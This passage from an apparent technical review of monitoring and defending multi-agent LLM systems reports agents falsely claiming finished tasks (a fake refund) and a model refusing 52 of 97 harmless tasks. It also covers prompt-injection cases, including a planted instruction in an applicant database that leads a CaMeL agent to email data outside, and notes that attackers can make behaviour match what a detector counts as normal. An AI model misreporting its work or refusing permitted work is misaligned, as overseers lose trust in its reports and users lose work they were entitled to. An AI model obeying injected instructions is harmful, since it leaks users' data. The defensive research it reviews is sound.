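Some systems create an agent for a single job and delete it afterwards. Suppose the catalogue agent creates ten temporary agents to compare ten suppliers. None of them has a history from which to establish a normal message rate, and every link they form is new, so an alarm on new links would go off for each one.

One solution is to keep a baseline for each role instead of each agent. The operator could then compare each new price-checking agent with earlier ones, as long as the system labels the role correctly. Another solution is to compare the ten agents with one another within a run, as BlindGuard and XG-Guard do. This needs no history for individual agents, but both detectors still need normal runs for training and could fail if the same malicious catalogue page misled most of the ten.

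SentinelAgent's start-up stage uses role descriptions and permissions, so it could in principle cover an agent before it acts. But its design relies on security staff to review the expected behaviour, which is impractical for an agent that exists for a few seconds. They would have to approve a template for the role in advance.

The evaluations of these detectors all used agents that existed from the start of the run, so their performance on temporary agents is unknown. Temporary agents should affect rules about data the least. For example, if an agent reads a private key and a connection then carries that key to an unknown server, MAScope's confidentiality policy applies however long the agent has existed.

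## The case against relying on anomaly detection

Even a long history of normal runs may not show whether an unusual run is harmful. Sceptics conclude that operators should put most of their effort into limiting what agents can do, so that fewer deviations can cause harm.

The best-known doubts about anomaly detection predate language-model agents. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why companies so rarely used machine learning to detect network intrusions, despite years of research. They argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. They wanted to improve the research, and recommended narrow detectors designed for specific threats.

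### Sommer and Paxson's reasons, applied to agents

Machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to assume that they cover everything normal. "Outside the Closed World" calls this the closed world assumption.

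The objection applies in full to detectors that learn a baseline from past runs. Training on known attacks doesn't solve the problem, because new attacks may not resemble them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompt injection detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. All three had high rates of both false alarms and misses. An LLM judge avoids part of the problem because it can compare a run with the user's request instead of earlier runs.

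Errors also have worse consequences in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false intrusion alarm wastes an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. The same is true of errors in monitoring agents, and when harm is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. A false alarm is less disruptive if the detector checks each call before it runs, because the agent can try another approach after a refusal, but missing an irreversible action does just as much damage.

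Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that detecting a deviation doesn't explain it. A network log may show that a computer sent ten times its usual traffic, but not whether the cause was a theft or a backup. This objection is much weaker for agents, because a full transcript includes the task in words, such as a request for 400 prices. But the task description still omits a lot. For example, a request for printer paper doesn't specify whether the supplier may learn the department's balance.

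Finally, normal network traffic varies widely, even over short periods. Averages over longer periods are steadier but hide single events. Agents' runs vary too, but the task explains some of the variation, and a fixed workflow limits it. Variation is therefore a weaker objection to anomaly detection for the purchasing system than for an agent that investigates a fall in sales.

### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

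People often give agents work that nobody has done in quite the same way before. How much a new execution path reveals about harm depends on how often harmless runs also take new paths. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given a new path = prior odds × P(new path | harmful) / P(new path | harmless)

Suppose 80% of harmful runs take a path that no earlier run took. Such a path multiplies the odds of harm by 80 if only 1% of harmless purchasing runs take one, but only doubles them if 40% of the sales agent's harmless runs do. New paths are therefore least informative on open-ended tasks, where harmless runs often take them and operators have no fixed workflow to check against.

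Operators can partly answer this by watching for narrower kinds of novelty. The sales agent may query its databases in any order, but few harmless runs would send customer data to an address that no earlier run had used.

An agent can also cause harm through a familiar sequence of actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email. The email may be safe if its text depends only on a public document, but unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even though the agent uses the same tool in both cases. Anyone who knows what a detector counts as normal can also try to make an agent's behaviour match it.

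Palumbo and colleagues use a fixed rule. Their monitor tracks which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. It blocks an email to an outside recipient if those messages and results include both untrusted and confidential material, regardless of how common such emails are.

### Least privilege and human approval

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Agents often start with much more. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), they have full access to all their connected tools and data by default, even when an attacker may be controlling them.

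*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which designers can restrict access. The purchasing system could have a limit at each one:

| Level | Limit |
|---|---|
| Available tools | The catalogue agent can't see the submission tool |
| Use at this step | The submission tool works only after a budget approval |
| Arguments | Orders can go only to approved suppliers |
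| Data returned | The budget tool returns "approved" or "refused", without the balance |
| Delegation | A temporary price-checking agent can read the catalogue but can't place orders |

The limit on returned data would prevent the budget leak, in which each agent's behaviour looked acceptable on its own. If the agents never receive the balance, they can't pass it to the supplier.

The system can require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as large payments. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as most testers did in Anthropic's study. Approval is therefore more useful if the system asks for it rarely.

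Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also propose the stricter principle that an agent should be designed so that no untrusted text it reads can trigger a consequential action. They consider filters that look for malicious text useful but unreliable, because an attacker can still fool both the agent and the filter.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts much of this principle into practice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and extend it to groups of agents. A CaMeL agent has three parts:

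1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order, including any branches.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts whatever the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before each tool call.

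If a catalogue page contains hidden instructions to email the order elsewhere, the agent can't follow them because its program has no such step. The page could still supply a false price or address. Preventing that requires a policy, such as only accepting addresses from an approved list.

Protecting each agent in this way does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's program copied the summary, including this instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the message as a trusted request and added a step to its program to send the email.

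The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but can refer to the values only by name. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no security policies, so they measured how well the design stops attackers from adding steps, but not how well policies stop them from altering values.

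### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers also measured how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack. They used MultiAgentDojo (their version of AgentDojo) and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
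| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss in task performance modest for the strongest models, which understates it. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo and Fable 5's fell by 20.5 on AssetOpsBench, nearly a quarter of the tasks each model otherwise completed. Most of the loss came from CaMeL itself, not from the new rules for messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent,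 so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

CaMeL's benefit also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding it brought drawbacks and no measured gain. This result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe, since the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of a determined attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model.

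Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. If the catalogue shows that an item is discontinued, an ordinary agent can look for a replacement, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

### Progent's adjustable permissions

Progent, Shi and colleagues' own system, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list from the user's request and can propose changes after a tool returns new information. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current list allows and A(P′) the set under the proposed list, the change takes effect automatically only if

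A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic solver checks that the new list allows nothing the old one did not, so a language model misled by an attacker can't give the agent more access on its own. Any expansion needs approval, which the operator can leave to a person or a fixed setting.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of the permission changes were expansions, so a human approver would see few requests. With manual approval, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject malicious addresses.

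*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete permissions, which people can easily get wrong. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that designs like these also need tools with clearly defined meanings, which agents that operate a browser or phone often lack. For example, a permission to click on the screen specifies little about what the click will do.

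### Harm within the limits

Limits on an agent's actions are the better protection when an operator can name a dangerous action in advance and can't undo it. They do much less to prevent harm from permitted actions, such as buying printers instead of printer paper. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks of this kind, and they excluded two from their AgentDojo tests, both of which steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

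Authorised users can also misuse their access. CaMeL and Progent treat the user's request as trustworthy, so if an employee asks for a games console for private use, the planning model may write a program to order it. A cap on the number of calls would stop the bulk copying in Google's inventory example, but it could also block a genuine stocktake. A detector could instead flag the session for someone to check.

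Detection can also show operators where their limits are wrong. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) warns that fixed permissions can withhold access that a task needs while granting access to something sensitive and unrelated. Repeated refusals of harmless calls suggest the first problem, and permissions that no run has used suggest the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several agents can combine. In the purchasing system, one agent can read balances and another can write to suppliers, and the designers might not notice the danger until a trace shows a balance passing between the two agents.

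Strict limits can cause silent failures. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The parent agent had written its program before this answer arrived, and the program used the substitute data without checking it. Because these runs took only permitted steps, a monitor would have to compare the result with the original request to find the error.

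## Which detectors do best when tested side by side

TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on its clinic agent and LumiMAS averaged 0.754, but these scores aren't comparable because the two tests used different agents and different failures. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a fairer comparison because each ran several detectors on the same traces. Their results differ a great deal. The best detector in one study classified 98% of runs correctly, while LLM judges in two others did little or no better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decided which runs were abnormal.

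### Two assistants with labels from a script

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected runs from two multi-agent systems. A stock market assistant had three agents and nine tools, and a research and writing assistant had nine agents and six tools. The researchers varied the user's question, the agents' instructions (some of them deliberately vague) and the backbone (the language model that drives an agent). They report 4,275 stock market runs and 894 research and writing runs, but their counts of normal and abnormal stock market runs add up to 4,725, and their published scores fit the larger number.

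A run counted as abnormal if it had at least one of three faults:

- **Drift:** the run left the path that an expert had written down for that question.
- **Cycle:** an agent or tool ran more than once.
- **Error:** a step recorded an error status.

Pathak and colleagues also describe context lost between agents and answers that omit requested information, but their labels don't cover these faults, so a run with no other fault counted as normal.

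The detectors worked from 16 features of each run, such as token counts, timings and the number of tools used. The table shows the accuracy of the best detector for each kind of training data. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. SVDD learns a boundary around the normal runs and flags whatever falls outside it. K-means sorts runs into clusters and treats small or sparse clusters as abnormal.

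| Detector | Training data | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and abnormal runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Flagging every run | None | 62% | 64% |

Although SVDD looks almost as good as XGBoost here and could help operators who have no labelled failures, its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 12 of the 49 normal runs in the research and writing test, compared with 6 for XGBoost.

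The labels also made the task easier than it sounds. A cycle was defined as any repeated step, so a detector can identify one by comparing the total number of steps with the number of different steps. Features of this kind had the most influence on both detectors. An operator could find every cycle and every error by running the labelling script instead of training a detector, and would need an expert's description of the right path only to find drift.

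The abnormal runs that looked most like normal ones were short detours with no repeats or errors. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 abnormal stock market runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three others. The purchasing run that skips the budget check has much the same form.

### Escape rooms with known answers

*MAADBench* avoids hand-labelling altogether. A program generates puzzles together with their answers, and it can then label every step automatically.

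The puzzles take place in a virtual escape room. In a simple puzzle, a note contains a maths problem and a hint about a thermometer. An observer agent has to pick the real note from among fakes, and a second agent solves the problem. The observer then finds the working thermometer, and a third agent adds the answer to its reading, converting units if necessary. Finally, the observer checks whether the puzzle is solved. The hardest rooms have four puzzles and a planning agent that chooses their order, because solving one puzzle can permanently lock another.

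A step is labeled abnormal if its output differs from the generated answer, even when the agent did correct arithmetic on a wrong number from another agent.

The researchers ran 200 rooms with five backbone models, with and without unit-conversion tools and at up to three randomness settings. This produced 5,200 traces for $394, so repeating the test with newer models would be cheap. Failures were common, and none were planted. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 completed 17%.

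This benchmark calls a failed step silent if the agents still solved the puzzle, which is nearly the opposite of the usual sense, where the run misses its goal. The share of failed steps that were silent ranged from 7.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Every planning error was silent, since a bad order can leave the current puzzle solvable and only ruin a later one.

### Scores of 25 detectors

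The detectors had to find abnormal steps, which made up 19.7% of the 17,180 steps in the dataset. The researchers used 80% of the steps for training and the rest for testing. The judges were four versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters.

| Training data | Best AUROC | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4 E4B as a judge, 0.60 | Isolation Forest (isolates outliers with random splits), 0.54 |
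| Normal steps only | DOMINANT (an autoencoder for graphs), 0.70 | Plain autoencoder, 0.51; BlindGuard, 0.42 |
| Normal steps and 5% of the abnormal ones | DeepSAD (draws normal steps together and pushes abnormal ones away), 0.80 | G-Safeguard, 0.80; Gemma 4 31B with six examples, 0.63 |
| All steps labelled | XGBoost, 0.88 | Random Forest (a vote among decision trees), 0.86; G-Safeguard, 0.83 |

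The best detector trained with full labels scores 0.28 higher than the best one trained without labels. On ADBench, a well-known collection of tabular datasets, the gap is about 0.20. DeepSAD closed most of the 0.28 gap with labels for only 5% of the abnormal training steps, or about 135 steps.

BlindGuard scored below 0.5 in the escape rooms, compared with 0.60 to 0.94 in its own tests. The escape rooms have no attackers, and the agents have different jobs instead of all answering the same question, so the low score is some evidence that comparing agents with one another works badly in a team of specialists.

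The overall scores also have a weakness, because a detector can do well just by recognizing which types of step fail most often. The final update failed 42.7% of the time, while the check on whether the puzzle was solved failed only 0.5% of the time. If the five main steps of a puzzle occur equally often, a rule that ranks each step by the failure rate of its type, without reading anything the agents wrote, would have an AUROC of about 0.82, higher than DeepSAD's.

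*MAADBench* also has scores for each type of step separately, where a rule of this kind would get 0.5. The averages put the detectors closer together:

| Detector | All steps together | Average within each type |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DeepSAD | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B, six examples | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no examples | 0.59 | 0.64 |

DOMINANT no longer leads the other detectors that don't use failure labels, and the largest judge overtakes DeepSAD, but XGBoost stays in front. The judges did worst on planning errors, where all four scored between 0.19 and 0.36 when given no examples. They tended to rate the bad choices as less suspicious than the good ones, perhaps because a bad choice looks sensible unless the reader works through the later puzzles.

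### Backbones and chains of errors

The AUROC of the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, also depended on which backbone model had produced the trace, varying by almost 0.38 between backbones with six examples. Detection was generally easiest on DeepSeek-R1's traces and hardest on those of the GPT models. The detectors with more labels varied less, but their training data included traces from all five backbones, so the test doesn't measure how well they would do after an operator switched to a new one.

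When several steps of one puzzle failed, most detectors had trouble catching the first. XGBoost caught 38% of first errors, 65% of middle ones and 67% of last ones. In the purchasing system, an alarm on the last step would come too late. DOMINANT, by contrast, caught 53% of first errors and 2% of last ones. For these figures, each detector flagged exactly as many steps as were abnormal in the test set, a number no operator would know.

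First errors seem to be hard to detect mainly because of the kinds of step on which they occur. In each group of detectors, average recall on first errors was at most four percentage points lower than recall on the same kinds of step in general. The data therefore give only weak support to the idea that errors become easier to detect as they spread.

### Distance from successful runs

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a detector that learns only from agents' internal activations in successful runs. The detectors above had no access to these activations. The test used τ-bench, in which a single agent, rather than a team, serves a simulated airline or shop customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what it tells the customer.

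Just before each step, the detector records the activations hₜ, a list of d numbers. For the agent in the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096. The score of the step is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − mean) / sd‖ / √d

where the mean and standard deviation (sd) of each number come from the successful runs. In words, the detector works out how many standard deviations each number is from its usual value, then combines these into one typical distance. A step from an ordinary successful run scores about 1.

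In a made-up example with two activations, the means are 10 and 5 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. A step with activations of 16 and 9 is 3 and 4 standard deviations above their means. The length of (3, 4) is 5, and dividing by √2 gives the step a score of about 3.5. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, the results were:

| What the detector used | AUROC |
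|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Embedding of the agent's text | 0.551 |
| LLM judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 |

Counting steps takes no model, and it beat every detector except the one that used activations. The size of that detector's lead over step counting is less certain, because Naagarajan and Streif's main tests compare it only with transcript length and the text embedding. It clearly outperformed both. On airline tasks, the activations and the step count are nearly tied, at 0.783 and 0.769. On shop tasks the activations lead by 0.794 to 0.585, but only 18 of those runs succeeded. Longer runs also have more chances to include an unusual step, and correcting for transcript length lowered the activations' overall AUROC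 to 0.679.

Failed runs with no tool errors are the hardest for ordinary monitoring to find. On these runs, the detector that used activations had an AUROC of 0.624, only slightly better than guessing.

The judge labeled 99% of the runs failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability the judge assigned to "failure", but the ranking was still no better than chance. They tried only one judge with one set of instructions, and the judge couldn't see the database. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end in the same handover to a human as a failed one.

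### Judges and confident agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges under more favorable conditions. It examined false success, in which an agent says it has finished a task but the database shows it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when no refund exists. Of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 616 were false successes. They made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the lowest and highest shares among the backbone models.

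Advani tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. The instructions varied from a plain question to a checklist or a turn-by-turn review. The highest AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen.

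The judges seem to have taken confident wording as evidence of success. Three of them rated failed runs as much more complete when the runs ended with words such as "successfully" than when the agent reported the problem.

A simple classifier did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message and passes the counts to XGBoost. Its score depended heavily on how far the test runs differed from the training runs:

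| New in the test runs | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a random split) | 0.94 |
| The backbone | 0.91 |
| The task | 0.83 |
| The domain (from airline to shop, or the reverse) | 0.67 |

The classifier performed well with new backbones, but in a new domain it was barely better than the best judge. The first row also casts doubt on the supervised scores in *MAADBench*. That benchmark splits its data by step, so steps from one run can be in both the training and test sets, and each step's text features include everything the agents wrote before it. If the supervised scores fell as far as Advani's did on new tasks, XGBoost would lose much of its lead over the largest judge.

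The classifier is probably better than the best judge, but Advani's claim that it finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review is unreliable. With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about a fifth of them. The AUROC comparison, 0.83 for the classifier against 0.64 for the judge, doesn't have this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

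These results seem to conflict with Mohammadi's support-desk test, where a judge that read every step caught all 200 planted faults that left the reply unchanged. The types of fault explain some of the difference. A missing eligibility check is visible in the list of steps, while a false success may involve only one missing or incorrect database change. Mohammadi's judge also did much worse on the agent's own mistakes than on planted ones.

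### A rule that always names the last step

Some monitors also identify the step at which a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif compared several of these monitors with a rule that always picks the last step. On three of their sets of τ-bench failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested on those sets did as well.

The rule succeeds because of how the failures were labeled. For each failed run, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agent's changes on a fresh database to find the first one after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the main set had such a step. In the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, so no single step had caused the failure. The convention for these runs was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. Some runs had only one step to choose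 from. On failures where replay found a decisive step, a fixed rule did hardly better than a random choice.

A judge can also score lower because it defines the failure step differently from the people who labelled the data. In one set of airline failures, Mistral Small 24B identified the labelled step 41% of the time. This rose to 85% after the researchers told it to choose the point at which the agent gave up.

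Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed rule:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule among "first", "middle" and "last"

This changes the meaning of some published scores on Who&When, the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*:

| Part of Who&When | Best fixed rule | Best result in the original study | RAFFLES, a later system |
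|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from hand-built systems | 12.1% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| Runs from automatically generated systems | 15.9% | 25.4% | 51.6% |

On the hand-built systems, the original study's best method did worse than a fixed rule of always naming the last step. On the other part, its advantage over the fixed rule is small enough to be chance. RAFFLES clearly beats the fixed rule on both parts. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results and found that six beat the fixed rule by more than chance would explain, so some methods do locate errors by reading the run. TrajAD guards against a similar problem by requiring a description of the error.

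### Test sets and working systems

In these four studies the agents made their own mistakes, which is an improvement on the planted or provoked failures in the tests of TraceAegis, TrajAD and LumiMAS. But the share of abnormal cases was usually far above what an operator would tolerate in a working system:

| Study | Share abnormal |
|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | About 62% and 64% of runs |
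| *MAADBench* | 19.7% of steps |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 90% of runs |
| Advani | About 7% of runs for the classifier, nearly half for the judges |

Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the share of runs that fail, but AUROC doesn't. How well a detector does also depends on the kind of failure. An agent that fails 90% of its tasks often gives up early, and a detector that is good at noticing this may be of little use with a stronger agent that fails rarely and in subtler ways.

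The judges Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 24B are much smaller than the largest models available, and Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Their poor results are good evidence against using those models as they were tested, but weak evidence about how well a frontier model from late 2026 would do, especially one that can query the database.

Simulated customers can also distort the scores. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 32B as the customer, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activations' AUROC rose slightly. Real customers would presumably behave differently from both models.

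*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed the tests of eleven detectors, including TraceAegis, SentinelAgent and TrajAD. Three had no test under conditions that had changed since training, and eight had only a limited one, such as a set of new tasks. None had a full test on a second benchmark. The selection wasn't systematic, so other detectors may have had better tests.

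None of the four comparisons uses traffic from a working system. Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls comes closer, but it doesn't include any other detectors. The comparisons also leave out explicit workflow rules, which would take little compute to run on the same traces.

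## Whether a non-deterministic system has a stable baseline

Agents can vary from run to run and still have a stable baseline, provided that their normal runs stay within a range narrow enough to learn and that range doesn't shift too quickly. Similarly, nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but a die that lands on six half the time is clearly loaded. Without a stable baseline, even the best detector in these tests would be of little use.

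### Why the same request gives different runs

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Small chances of an unusual choice add up over a run. If an agent makes ten choices and takes the usual option 95% of the time at each, only about 60% of its runs follow the usual path throughout.

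Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, it often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic can change which token is most probable.

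Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". This difference is harmless, but an agent that words a search slightly differently may get different results and base its next steps on them.

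Software that always adds numbers in the same order made all 1,000 texts identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, it raised processing time by about 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version.

Exact arithmetic helps only if the model's input is also identical, and for working agents it rarely is. Prices change and items sell out, so the same catalogue search can return different results. Earlier runs also cause some of the changes in input. For example, each purchase lowers the department's balance, so the budget agent may reject the fortieth identical order.

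When agents work in parallel, timing also varies between runs. If one supplier's website is slower in one run and another's is slower in the next, the catalogue agent will receive their prices in a different order.

Memory can also carry differences from one run to another. An agent that saved a note about a late delivery might choose another supplier next month. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) has some indirect evidence that carried-over information matters. With that information held fixed, the models were almost perfectly consistent, so random sampling alone didn't explain why they were unstable over several turns. However, the study tested language models on questions about students' everyday decisions, not agents with tools.

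### Measurements of repeated runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation began with the models. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs:

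similarity = 1 − (edits that turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one call. The purchasing runs L → C → B → S and L → C → C → B → S differ by one added call, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Yagubyan compared arguments by calculating the share of values that the two runs had in common at each step.

| Type of task | Similarity of tool order | Similarity of arguments |
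|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Retrieving data | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Computation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The agents were fairly consistent about which tools they used and in what order, and less consistent about the details. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. But the gap between tool order and arguments is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the argument measure compares runs step by step. In the two purchasing runs, the extra search shifts every call after it by one step, so the measure compares different tools at the third and fourth steps. The argument score would be 0.5 even if each tool's arguments had been the same in both runs. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem.

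*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required combining information from several documents. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different paths, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. When 20 questions were run five times each at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.0 path, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama averaged 2.3. So temperature zero made some models' paths repeatable, at least with three simple tools and a fixed collection of documents.

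These results are fairly encouraging for baselines on narrow tasks, since the runs mostly followed a few paths. It is less clear whether an unusual path is a sign of failure. Yagubyan found that agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where tool order was most consistent and 61.2% where it was least consistent, and concluded that a run that departs from a reference is more likely to fail. But Yagubyan compared different tasks and models, not runs of the same task, so hard tasks may cause both more variation and more failures. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied paths and wrong answers weakened, and for Claude it disappeared. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions produced at most two paths in ten runs but usually a wrong answer.

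Yagubyan also recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. Even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so that share is not surprising. Mehta found that agreement between runs at the second step predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. In the purchasing system, the budget check comes third, so this monitor would miss a run that skipped it.

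Variation in tool-call arguments did not predict failure in Yagubyan's test, and he calls it benign. That label is reasonable for search terms and date formats, but the test contained no attacks, and the call that misdirects the file differs from a legitimate call only in an argument. A detector could allow any search term and still require files to go to a familiar address.

The most common path can also be wrong. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, IBM researchers ran a three-agent system 290 times on the calculation 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The manager agent's instructions were to delegate all calculations, but in most runs it called the maths tools itself. A baseline fitted to these runs would have treated the violation as normal, and might have flagged the runs in which the manager delegated correctly.

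### Four agents and 369,600 correct orders

Variation in timing can make a system look far less predictable than it is. Suppose the catalogue agent creates four temporary agents to check one supplier each. Each temporary agent searches the supplier's site, reads the price and saves it, always in that order. The four agents don't depend on one another, so their steps can mix in any way. Twelve steps have 12! possible orders, but each agent's three steps can appear in only one of their 3! = 6 orders. The number of correct sequences is therefore

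12! / (3!)⁴ = 479,001,600 / 1,296 = 369,600

A detector that compares exact sequences would flag almost every run. Even 1,000 good runs on record would cover at most 0.3% of the correct sequences. Some orders are more likely than others because some suppliers' sites are usually slower, but the operator would still need a very large number of runs.

Forrest and colleagues' method of storing adjacent pairs works better, since these 12 steps can form only 116 different adjacent pairs. However, it can miss a skipped step. If one agent saves a price without reading it, and another agent's step falls between the search and the save, every adjacent pair still matches a stored one.

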